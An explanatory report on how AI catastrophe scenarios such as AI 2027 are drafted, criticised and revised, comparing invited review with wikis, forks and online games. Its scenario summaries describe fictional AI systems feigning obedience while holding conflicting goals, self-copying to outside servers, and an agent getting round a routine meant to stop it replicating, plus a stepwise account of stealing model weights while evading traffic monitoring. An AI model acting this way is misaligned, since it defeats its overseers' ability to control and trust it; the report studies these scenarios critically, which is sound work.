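# Open collaborative writing of AI catastrophe scenarios as a test of assumptions about AI risk

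## What a catastrophe scenario is, and how it differs from a forecast

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that an advanced AI system could escape human control. This claim is hard to argue for or against because it doesn't specify which system escapes, on whose computers, in what year, or what happens afterward. One response is to write a catastrophe scenario, which is a story of the event with specific dates. The writers show it to people who know about its parts, let them criticize or rewrite whatever they find implausible, and then revise it. "Catastrophe" is used loosely here, as in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), to mean harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order, with human extinction as the most extreme case.

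Writing a scenario month by month raises questions about how each event could happen. Suppose the AI system escapes in March. It is a very large file, so it has to get out of the datacentre unnoticed, and it then needs a great many specialised chips that someone else owns and pays to run. The writer has to decide who was using those chips in February, whether the company logs large transfers and anyone reads the log, why the system left, and what it does in April.

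The best-known text of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), shows how writing a scenario can make a general claim about AI risk more specific. In January 2027 of the story, a fictional company's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into outside servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it ever got out. The tests don't show whether it would do so. In August, American officials draw up plans for a rogue AI, and the company agrees to an emergency shutdown system for its datacentres. In September, a later model, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with the company's, but it doesn't try to escape. The company keeps giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it looks obedient, and an escape would end that. The scenario had to describe what such a model would do, and it describes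 a slow loss of control inside the company. That account may be wrong, but it is specific enough for readers to dispute.

### Scenarios, forecasts and threat models

A scenario describes, step by step, how events could unfold. Its writer claims that these events are possible, but not necessarily likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability and a way to check it. An example, with an invented number, is "There is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI model will have copied itself to outside servers without permission." Once the deadlines for enough forecasts have passed, anyone can measure how accurate the forecaster was. A scenario without probabilities can't be scored this way, even if half of its steps come true.

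Catastrophe scenarios are related to risk narratives and threat models. A risk narrative is the causal story behind a claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. It may be only a few sentences long. For example, training rewards a system for appearing honest, the system becomes good at appearing honest, and its overseers stop detecting its dishonesty. A threat model is less detailed. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, uses the term for a description of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or permanent disempowerment or dystopia) and the immediate pathway to it. The three differ mostly in how much they specify. A threat model describes a route to disaster, a risk narrative adds the causes along the way, and a scenario also includes dates and what the people involved do each month.

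The word "scenario" is used less consistently outside AI. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) calls it a basic but contested concept in futures studies. Some writers use it to mean a state of the world at a future date, and others use it to mean the course of events that leads there. The paper sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered, which is now a standard approach. Predictive scenarios deal with what will happen, exploratory ones with what can happen, and normative ones with how to reach a chosen target. The paper includes predictive scenarios but grants that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would not have called them scenarios.

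Recent writing on AI has examples of each. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British government study from June 2026, is exploratory. *AI 2040: Plan A* is normative. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, introduced the plan in *AI 2040* (2026) as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios reported on it in July 2026 in *First look* (2026). *AI 2027* itself is predictive, since *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the same group, calls it a "descriptive forecast", though that label needs some care.

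### Possible, plausible, probable

*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. A scenario is plausible if its steps fit together and informed readers can follow them without finding one they think would not happen. Its probability depends on how much of the whole range of outcomes it covers. Judging a scenario plausible therefore doesn't assign it a probability. Five incompatible scenarios can all be plausible, but at most one can be more likely than not.

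Much of the scenario tradition requires only that a scenario be plausible. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) describes scenario writing as a method that aims at plausible futures rather than prediction, which its practitioners think is impossible. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work.

*AI 2027* is hard to classify as either a scenario or a forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors call it their "best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. In the story, AI overtakes the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. But they explain in the notes that the

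story shows something like their mode (the outcome they thought most likely), and that their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) was somewhat later.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, even though the forecaster sees an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% in that year.

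*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the median forecasts for AGI when the scenario was published in April 2025 as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. Lifland had therefore put his name to a scenario in which AGI arrives about four years before his median. That was not dishonest, because a scenario has to pick some year and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But "best guess" then means the best single path to describe, and the chance that events follow that path in every detail is even lower than the chance that AGI arrives in that year.

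AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and others had implied that the group was confident of 2027, and had then compared that year, an older modal estimate, with newer medians. By the group's own record, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 in the title overstates the shift as three and a half years. The group concedes that it had not shown its medians prominently, and in November 2025 it added a paragraph on the point to the foreword of *AI 2027*. It has since revised its dates again.

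The text begins close to a forecast and gradually becomes a scenario in the full sense. A note on mid-2025 has AI agents scoring 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. Anyone could check that figure within months, though it too comes without a probability. Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends. After that, they warn, AI systems that speed up AI research make everything much less predictable. When the story reaches October 2027, they compare their position to that of someone guessing the moves of a far better chess player.

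### Two ways to build one

Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, worked through step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and proceed, and he and Wiener later turned to wider futures in *The Year 2000* (1967). Around 1970, planners at the oil company Shell adapted the technique to give executives a few contrasting futures to test their plans against. Shell still publishes such sets, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pairs narratives of social development with modelled economic baselines. On AI, Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", from August 2021, followed a single timeline year by year, and AI Impacts, a research group, began its AI Vignettes Project the same year to gather short future histories of this kind. Most government and think-tank work on AI has stayed closer to Shell's approach of using several contrasting futures.

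The Shell style, in its current form, starts from a list of uncertainties and combines them. For its first set of AI scenarios, made in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five factors that looked both important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030. This produced 32 combinations. The team struck out those whose outcomes made no sense together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those up as narratives.

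The 2026 edition uses the same method but separates labour displacement from adoption, for a total of six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios ("Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"), continues in two ("Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy"), and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off", where misaligned systems, which do not act as their developers intend, pose severe risks. All five scenarios leave out new action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them.

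The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method. Its researchers listed 25 parameters, cut them to nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold. This gave 512 possible worlds. The researchers ruled some out by examining pairs and triplets of parameters, grouped the rest into about ten families, and ended with five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

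CFG built assumptions into its scenarios when it chose which combinations to exclude. It ruled out worlds without an international treaty in which one developer leads all its competitors by at least a year while the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. This exclusion assumes that the leading developer is not Chinese, although it looks like plain logic. CFG also dropped the case in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It says openly that it did so because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought the case unlikely. The frequency of misuse across the five stories therefore doesn't indicate how probable misuse is. CFG says in *The future of AI* that it chose the scenarios to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible.

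Writing one causal history forward in time is a different kind of work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Lifland, a forecaster, wrote it with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. The story begins in mid-2025 and goes month by month from January 2027. The team wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

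*AI 2027* has two endings, which differ in whether the fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps using Agent-4 at nearly full speed with a Chinese rival two months behind. The authors say they wrote the "race" ending first, without steering towards it. They wanted humans to remain in control in the "slowdown" ending, and found it harder to write. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

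The theft of an AI model illustrates the difference between the two approaches. CFG's 25 parameters included whether AI companies have good enough information security to stop thieves, but this was left out of the final nine because the researchers thought it mattered mainly through its effect on other parameters. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and telling that story required specifying how. The thieves use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the model from each, in chunks of roughly 100 gigabytes. They keep each server's transfer below a gigabyte per second to avoid a visible spike in traffic, and the active part of the operation takes under two hours. A security engineer can check these numbers and identify any that are wrong. The grid has no comparable detail to check, but it covers worlds in which nobody steals a model,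 which the single history in *AI 2027* leaves out.

### The three claims

The method this report examines takes one possible course of events and opens it to criticism. Its value depends on three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

1. Detail exposes bad assumptions. AI Futures Project holds that many policy proposals for AGI fall apart once someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better.
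2. More critics expose more of them. The 100-odd people who commented on *AI 2027* did so as advisers to its authors, who kept control of the text. The claim is that widening the circle further, in the end to anyone who cares to edit, goes on turning up mistakes that matter.
3. A text that survives this treatment is better evidence about the risk than the bare claim it started from. The authors of *AI 2027* believe a mild version, since they say that painting the whole picture can make them realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. The Government Office for Science claims nothing of the sort for its five scenarios.

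## How a scenario is drafted, criticised and revised

The usual procedure comes from AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). A writer drafts a vignette (a short scenario written as a future history), asks other people whether it is realistic, and revises it in response. The writer repeats the last two steps "until realism critiques subside".

AI Impacts' first purpose was to check that abstract views about the future of AI have "plausible concrete instantiations", including both stories in which AI kills everyone and proposals for keeping AI safe. It also hoped that writers would improve their intuitions and notice recurring themes, and that a wide enough collection would reduce bias in how people imagine the future. The collection may not reduce that bias, however, because AI Impacts had no systematic way of choosing which scenarios to write. If most of the vignettes end badly, that may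 only reflect who took part.

The organisers wanted small, specific criticisms. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, announced an online workshop for 25 and 26 June and gave two examples. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The other was a question about why and how twenty nations in a writer's story would promise each other not to build AI agents. The first is about an actor the writer has forgotten, and the second is about causes the writer has left out. A critic can ask either question without having a view on whether AI is dangerous overall.

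In a made-up draft, a company discovers in May that its model has copied itself to outside servers, and releases a more capable model in July. When a critic asks how the government would respond, the writer could add an emergency order in June, but would then have to explain how the July release went ahead. The writer could instead have the company keep the discovery secret, but then someone would have to stop its engineers from talking. Either revision changes what can happen in August, so the new version needs another round of criticism.

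Workshop participants didn't need literary skill or realistic views, and they could come just to criticise. Kokotajlo recalled in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that people understood the task in different ways. He wrote a dated timeline that began in the present. Many others wrote something closer to ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of a character in 2035 who talks to her AI husband. The realism of such a story is hard to criticise because it skips the years in which the doubtful steps would have to happen.

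### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo thinks his post "What 2026 looks like" began as a few hours' writing at the workshop and then took him about two months of half-time work. He wrote an account of 2022, treated it as settled, asked what would follow in 2023, and continued this way up to 2026. He worked forward because most authors choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it. An author who does this can always add whatever coincidence the ending needs.

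The method also forces the writer to work out the consequences of each development. Once Kokotajlo had written a year in which everyone talked to chatbots, he had to consider that people would ask them about their feelings, and that companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He guessed that companies would train them to give a bland official line, and that customers would then demand more personality. He told Sun that he wouldn't have thought about any of this if he hadn't been going year by year.

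Choosing the most likely next step each time doesn't necessarily produce the most likely story. Suppose development A has a 60% chance in the first year and development B has a 40% chance. After A, five different second years are equally likely, at 20% each. After B, one particular second year has a 90% chance. A writer who picks the most likely development each year chooses A and then one of its five continuations, a path with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. The path through B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The writer can only discover this by exploring both branches to the end. The *AI 2027* team's habit of finishing a draft, discarding it and starting again helps here, because the second time the writers know where each choice leads, though it also gives them more opportunity to steer the story.

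The length of each time step may also affect how fast events unfold in a scenario. One reader of "What 2026 looks like" wondered whether someone writing in two-year steps would tell much the same story but spread it over twice as many years. This would be easy to test by giving two groups of writers the same starting point and different step lengths.

The published post stops at 2026. Kokotajlo has said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, so the public couldn't criticise the part of the story that matters most for AI risk.

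### Who may object, and who decides

Projects differ in how many people can object to a draft and in who decides what to do about an objection. At one extreme, the draft stays private, as with a scenario Kokotajlo wrote while he worked at OpenAI. One lesson he described to Sun is that when one company pulls ahead, its rivals gain a reason to call for regulation and transparency, because they are no longer winning. Readers outside the company can find that idea plausible, but they can't check the scenario it came from.

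A crowd-editable document, at the other extreme, is a text that people other than the original authors may change. On a wiki, they change it directly. In a Git repository, which programmers use to track versions of their code, they usually propose a change, and a maintainer accepts or refuses it. Anyone who dislikes the result can make a fork, a separate version that starts from the existing text.

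Writers of AI scenarios have used only part of this range. The drafts of *AI 2027* went to invited reviewers, and after publication a reader who writes as Yitzi wrote a variant of it, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*. A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, posted its work for public comment. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues mapped how AI might escape human control. In *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023) wrote out one possible path as a story, and another story, *A Friendly Face*, followed two weeks later.

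There seems to be no documented AI catastrophe scenario that anyone may edit, whether as a wiki, a shared document or a repository. The nearest thing is a short story inspired by AI safety. Its author, posting as Aprillion under Kokotajlo's announcement, asked readers to comment by opening a GitHub issue. An issue is a public comment attached to a repository, which stays open until somebody deals with it but doesn't change the text. Otherwise, people mostly comment on scenarios or fork them.

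| Degree of openness | Who can object | Who decides | What record remains | AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft | The author and perhaps colleagues | The author | Usually nothing public | Kokotajlo's scenario at OpenAI |
| Invited comments | People the authors choose | The authors | Comments in a private file, sometimes a public list of names | Drafts of *AI 2027* |
| Public comments | Any reader | The authors | A public thread beside the text | *Paths to failure*, *Agentic Mess*, *AI 2027* since publication |
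| Proposed edits | Any reader, by submitting new wording | A maintainer | Every proposal, with the maintainer's answer | None documented; Aprillion's story takes issues but these are not edits |
| Free editing | Any reader, by changing the text | Whoever edits last | Every version, if the software keeps a history | None documented |
| Forks | Anyone willing to write a version | The author of the fork | Two texts that part at a visible point | Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* |

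A project can fit different rows of the table at different times, as *AI 2027* did. Rows further down don't always give critics more influence over the original, because someone who forks a scenario has complete control, but only of the new text.

### The review of *AI 2027*

The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024. The team sent out drafts several times, and more than 100 people commented in the largest round, at the end of that month. The team then spent a couple of months working through the comments and building the website. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure built the site with the team, recalls that the drafts circulated as Google Docs and went through dozens of revisions, with comments from dozens and perhaps hundreds of people.

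Published counts of the people who reviewed *AI 2027* differ somewhat. Its front page mentions feedback from over 100 people, while AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says hundreds reviewed the text. The two figures may count different things, since someone can read a draft without leaving a useful comment. Just under 80 reviewers agreed to be named, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about near-term AGI.

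The reviewers on this list didn't necessarily agree with the result. Steve Newman, who is on it, argued publicly after publication that at least one bottleneck would hold AI research back. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the team's estimates of when these developments would arrive, published its own note on *AI 2027* that forecast much later dates. Someone who read only the story and the acknowledgements wouldn't learn of either disagreement.

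Comments helped the team remove mistakes more than they helped it decide what would happen. The team asked think-tank staff and congressional staffers in Washington what they expected to happen in politics. Kokotajlo summarised their answers by saying that nobody knows, so the team used its best guess and had J. D. Vance win the 2028 presidential election. The team also revised the story in response to events. In an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, became law. When this didn't happen, the team changed the story to one with no meaningful regulation.

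The tabletop exercises produced a different kind of criticism from comments on a draft, which mostly react to what the author has written. A player who speaks for the Chinese government has to work out what that government wants, including things the author never considered. When the writers reached the hardest part of 2027, they stopped to run several games and took ideas from them. AI Futures Project designed the exercise for 8 to 14 players and about four hours. It begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy.

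In one game, players asked their advanced AI systems to design a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which made a treaty easier to agree on. But the American president also used the device to test officials for loyalty, found that some were only pretending to be loyal, and set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. The team considered turning the record of a game directly into the scenario, but decided to write its own and choose which ideas to take from the games.

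At publication the team offered to pay for further criticism. It promised $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on a forecast important enough to have substantially altered the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Only about 15 alternative scenarios were submitted, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a datacentre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. He marked both down for plausibility. Because the team judged the entries itself and received so few, the contest is weak evidence about whether better alternatives exist.

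Whether a criticism changes a published scenario depends partly on who can edit the text, as an exchange about *AI 2027* shows. In one ending, the company catches its misaligned model, Agent-4, and locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate. Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 would let this happen, given that it could probably see the discovery coming. In the team's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had already thought of it and decided to keep the story as it was. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, or that the committee might make the decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. He also accepted that readers could take the point as an objection to the whole ending. The scene hasn't changed, and the objection and reply remain in a comment thread,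 whereas on a wiki Wei Dai could have rewritten the scene.

According to a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's blog, the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about whether this process amounts to peer review. Cowen thought the team should have submitted the work to a journal, and Mowshowitz replied that the public argument was the peer review. *AI 2027* probably had far more readers before publication than a journal article gets, but a journal would have added an editor with the power to refuse it.

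### What a fork can do that a comment can't

Yitzi's fork keeps the general setting of *AI 2027* but adds a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests, which together slow the growth in computing power and delay the rapid acceleration of AI research until the next decade. The *AI 2027* team replied that this could well happen. It explained that if a crash, a war and serious unrest each had a 30% chance, a story built from the most likely events would include none of them, because each is less likely than not. Yet if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

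The lack of a market crash doesn't make any particular month of *AI 2027* implausible. The problem only shows when someone asks how likely it is that the whole period passes without any large shock. This would have been hard to point out in a comment on a single passage, and is easier with a second story. Yitzi's version has the opposite weakness, because all its shocks happen together.

Forking a scenario is also an easy way to disagree with it. Kokotajlo encourages people to accept most of *AI 2027*, find the step they reject, and write their own continuation from there, so they don't have to repeat the research on computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* critiques the scenario section by section and digresses into alternative scenarios along the way. David Abecassis, who gave the *AI 2027* team early feedback, also wrote an alternate branch.

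Independently written stories can serve the same purpose if people compare them. In exercises that Kokotajlo described to Sun, participants had three hours to write a scenario and another hour to read each other's. At one of them, the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast AI progressed in them. Two people could then look for where their stories diverged. They might agree on the next three years and then find that one expects an explosion in AI capabilities and the other gradual economic change. That gives them a specific disagreement to discuss and a rough date by which they'll know who was right. The exercise ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and Kokotajlo couldn't put the scenarios online, so what the participants learned about each other's assumptions isn't available to anyone else.

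### The AI Safety Camp stories

Before writing any stories, O'Connell and colleagues at AI Safety Camp agreed to assume that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably be uncontrollable, that this would happen before anyone knew how to give it a provably beneficial goal, and that there was then a significant probability of existential catastrophe. They followed each path only to the point where humans lose control, and they asked readers to suggest additional paths. But stories that end at the loss of control can't test the assumption about what happens afterwards, however many people comment on them.

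In *Agentic Mess*, open-source developers build an AI agent that can improve itself, and they include a routine to stop it from making copies. The agent treats the resulting error message as a bug and finds a way round it. Its copies spread to outside servers, and the developers' attempts to remove them leave behind the versions that are hardest to detect. At the end, von Wendt and colleagues list the story's assumptions: open-source agents become a major movement, the leading companies don't build AGI first, and this kind of self-improvement works much better than anyone had demonstrated. They say they don't mean the story as a prediction.

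Kokotajlo commented that the best systems would always be in the big laboratories and the open-source models of the time weren't smart enough to start such a process, though he didn't find the story completely implausible. Von Wendt agreed. The team had chosen this path because few people had described it, and he said the next story would be more mainstream.

This exchange was friendly and useful, but it is unclear how the four-step procedure should handle it. The critic doubted two assumptions that the whole plot needs, and the author accepted the doubts without promising to change the plot. That is reasonable if the author claims only that the story is possible, but an author who claimed to describe the most likely future would have had to rewrite most of it. Critics need to know which claim they are checking before they can say whether they are satisfied.

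### When the criticism stops

AI Impacts' rule is to stop revising when critiques subside. Critiques could subside because the text is sound, but also because the critics got tired or gave up on the project.

A vignette can also draw no criticism because nobody read the relevant part. Donald Hobson responded to Kokotajlo's workshop announcement with a vignette in which AI makes it easy to generate persuasive ideologies, society breaks up into small civil wars, and scientific progress stalls for many years. No one in the thread replied, so the stopping rule, taken literally, would count this vignette as finished.

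*AI 2027* came with a technical supplement that estimated when AI would reach certain milestones. Reviewers of the later drafts received it, but by the team's account almost none of them looked at it. A few forecasters examined it closely, mainly to estimate its numerical inputs. No reviewer raised the objection that outside readers made soon after publication, that one of the supplement's models gives early dates for AGI almost regardless of the starting point. The team has since conceded that it implemented that part of the model in a quick-and-dirty way. Reviewers had paid far more attention to the story, so their large number was a poor guide to how thoroughly the supplement had been checked.

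A lack of criticism is better evidence that a passage is sound when more people have actually read it. Suppose a passage contains a mistake, and each careful reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that 100 readers all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so their silence is strong evidence that the passage is sound. With only five readers, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Someone who thought a mistake was 50% likely before those five read the passage should still think it about 44% likely if none of them reports one.

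The calculation for 100 readers also assumes that they don't share blind spots. If they all learned about AI risk from the same forums, they are likely to miss the same mistakes, and inviting another fifty people from those forums won't help much. This is a particular problem for invited review, because authors tend to invite people they know. Public comment could reach a wider group, but people who think the premise is silly don't usually take the time to correct a scenario's details.

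Critics who leave to write a fork have less reason to keep objecting to the original. Complaints may then fall even though the maintainers have fixed nothing, which makes the remaining discussion look more harmonious than it is. Bets are one way to keep a disagreement tied to the original text. Diego Basch has bet the *AI 2027* team $100 that AI won't reach its superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028. Neither side has to convince the other or change the text, and both have agreed on who will judge the result.

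Authors sometimes stop revising a scenario while criticisms remain. Before *AI 2027* came out, the team considered delaying the story's events by about a year to match Kokotajlo's later median date for AGI, but decided that this would take a lot of extra time and wouldn't really change the implications. That decision is understandable, and most long documents are published with some revisions left undone.

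A better stopping rule would require more than an absence of new objections. The maintainer would also record how many people had read each part, bring in readers who hadn't seen an earlier version, and list the objections the authors had rejected, with their reasons. A repository with public issues would do much of this automatically, even if only one person could edit the text. *AI 2027* named many of its reviewers when it was published but did not list their objections.

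## What happens when many people write or edit the same future

Nobody seems to have opened an AI catastrophe scenario to free editing, so evidence about what a crowd does to a text has to come from a novel, an encyclopedia, some online games and a series of studies on AI and the news. In these cases, extra contributors found errors, added possibilities the organisers might have missed, and sometimes removed whatever was unusual. A project can do well in one of these respects and badly in another.

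### Editing one shared text

On 1 February 2007, the publisher Penguin and De Montfort University in Leicester opened a wiki called *A Million Penguins* and invited the public to write a novel on it. According to the university's web page for the project, the wiki had about 250,000 page views and 9,000 edits within three weeks. By the time it closed in early March, it had received about 75,000 visitors and more than 11,000 edits. Of the 1,476 people who registered, 662 seem to have edited the text at least once, which is less than 1% of the visitors.

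Bruce Mason and Sue Thomas studied the project for the university and published a research report in 2008. *Author, Reader, Text* (Spencer 2011), a doctoral thesis on books written online, drew heavily on their figures. About 570 people edited the novel only once or twice, and about 380 of them made only small corrections. A user called Pabruce made 1,780 edits and another called Sentinel68 made 1,114, together about a quarter of the total. Pabruce mostly added and reworked his own text, while Sentinel68 tried to put other people's text in order.

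No coherent plot emerged. Characters appeared and vanished, and one observer counted 44 of them while the writing was still under way. Of the nearly 500 pages, 366 had no links to other pages. Some contributors liked this isolation. One advertised for a partner to work on the fantasy section because nobody else was touching it and it seemed "a quiet place to get some solid writing done". A user called YellowBanana deleted passages and filled the text with references to bananas. The editors couldn't decide whether this was vandalism or a contribution, so they asked the other writers what to do. They ultimately banned only a few people, including one who had wiped the welcome page.

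Vandals made things worse, but a well-behaved crowd would probably have struggled too, because a novel has too many dependencies between its parts, as the blog post *A million penguins at a keyboard…* pointed out near the start of the project. If someone changes Carlo to Conchita in the first chapter, somebody else has to make the change in all the others. The problem is more serious in a catastrophe scenario. An editor who found the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* implausible could delete it in a minute. But without the stolen model, the Chinese company's two-month gap behind OpenBrain would need another explanation, and so would the pressure that drives both endings.

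The contributors noticed this themselves. On the discussion pages they proposed locking finished chapters and agreeing on the main characters. Some wanted a restricted "Real Novel" alongside the one where anybody could do anything. Sentinel68 told one of the wiki's administrators that collaborative fiction needs clear communication about plot and genre, and an agreement to build on other people's work instead of removing it. In other words, some contributors wanted an effective maintainer, which the wiki lacked. Penguin did freeze the text at intervals so that its editors could catch up on the changes, which at times exceeded 100 edits an hour.

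Mason and Thomas concluded that the wiki had been the wrong way to find out whether a community could write a novel, and that the contributors had never formed a community. But the Institute for the Future of the Book, which studied online publishing, quoted their verdict that the writers had produced "an outstanding body of work", even if it wasn't one novel. That is a fair way to judge an experiment in fiction, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a scenario in which each month's events follow from the previous month's.

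Wikipedia has worked with the same kind of software and far more contributors, but its articles depend on each other much less than chapters do, and its editors have rules for ending arguments. *Problem #2*, an article in the online journal *Kairos*, points out that anyone may edit Wikipedia, but its community expects newcomers to follow existing standards. Its most active members also do a great deal of the work. By mid-2006, hundreds of them had each made more than 10,000 edits.

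This concentration isn't necessarily bad for the text. Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut found in 2008 that adding editors to a Wikipedia article improved its quality only when the editors coordinated well, and otherwise lowered it. When an article had many editors, it helped if a small group did most of the work and set the structure, but more discussion on the talk page did not help in the same way. A small group also did much of the work on "A Million Penguins", but the contributors never settled on a structure.

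A small group brings its own assumptions, however, and the political mix of the editors seems to matter. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's leanings from how much they contributed to conservative and to liberal articles. Politically balanced teams produced better articles than teams that leaned one way. The difference was clearest for political articles, but it also appeared in science. On the discussion pages, the balanced teams argued longer and more competitively, focused more on substance and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

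The study is observational, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of articles that attract both sides. It does give some support to bringing persistent sceptics into a scenario written by people worried about AI. But the editors in these teams could appeal to a common rule that a claim needs a published source. Scenario writers can use a source to settle how fast a datacentre can send out a file, but not whether a company's board will order a shutdown in 2029. Open editing is therefore likely to work best on the technical steps of a scenario and worst on what people decide to do, where the most stubborn editor can outlast the others.

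### Collecting many contributions without merging them

The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, avoided the problem of a shared plot by letting each person write a separate piece. In autumn 2008 it ran an online game called Superstruct, set in 2019. According to a mock press release reprinted in *Superstruct! Play the game, invent the future* (2008), a year-long supercomputer simulation by the fictional Global Extinction Awareness System had shown that humanity had 23 years left. Discover's *Forecasting the Future May Be a Matter of Fun and Games* described three of the game's five "super-threats": a pandemic of respiratory disease, climate refugees and hackers who bring down information networks. Players wrote about how they, their families and their communities would respond.

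More than 7,000 people played the game. According to *SUPERSTRUCT*, the Institute for the Future's blog post on the results, they wrote over 1,000 stories, started over 500 discussions and invented over 500 "superstructures", the game's term for new ways of organising people to deal with the threats. Even if every story had a different author, only about one player in seven would have written one.

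The institute's own forecasters, rather than the players, decided what this material meant. They spent five months analysing it alongside essays on subjects such as governance and geoengineering. They asked what "the next major evolutionary phase for human organization" would be, which is quite a different question from what a player would do in a pandemic. The first findings included a fifty-year scenario called "The Long Crisis", and the institute promised that a set of seven strategies would follow. It is hard to tell from this how much came from the players and how much the forecasters would have written anyway.

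The players also had no say over the premise. The organisers had chosen a respiratory pandemic as one of the threats before anyone started playing, so the one that began at the end of 2019 isn't evidence of the players' foresight. Superstruct could widen the range of responses people considered, but it wasn't designed to test whether the five threats were realistic or whether together they could end humanity in 23 years.

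The US Navy used a more argumentative format on its platform, Massive Multiplayer Online Wargame Leveraging the Internet (MMOWGLI). The Institute for the Future and the Naval Postgraduate School created it for the Office of Naval Research, and the school had hosted more than 20 games by 2016, according to *How Gamification Can Break Down Bureaucracy and Address Real World Problems* (2016). The maritime news site Marine Link reported that organisers post a few "root cards", and players place their own cards on top to build on an idea, counter it, refine it or ask for more information. Promising chains of cards become the basis for action plans.

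A player who objects to a card leaves it in place, so the idea and the objection both stay visible. This makes the game better suited than a wiki to criticizing a scenario. If the root card were "the model copies itself to outside servers in March", one player could counter that the company would notice the traffic, and another could reply that nobody reads the log. A later reader would see the whole exchange instead of only the final wording.

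Turnout was better than for Penguin's novel, perhaps because the organisers sought out players interested in the subject. The local news site LexLeader reported that a 2011 game on piracy off Somalia drew 2,000 registrants, of whom 800 were active. A later game for a naval aviation centre invited roughly 6,000 people and had over 600 active players in ten days.

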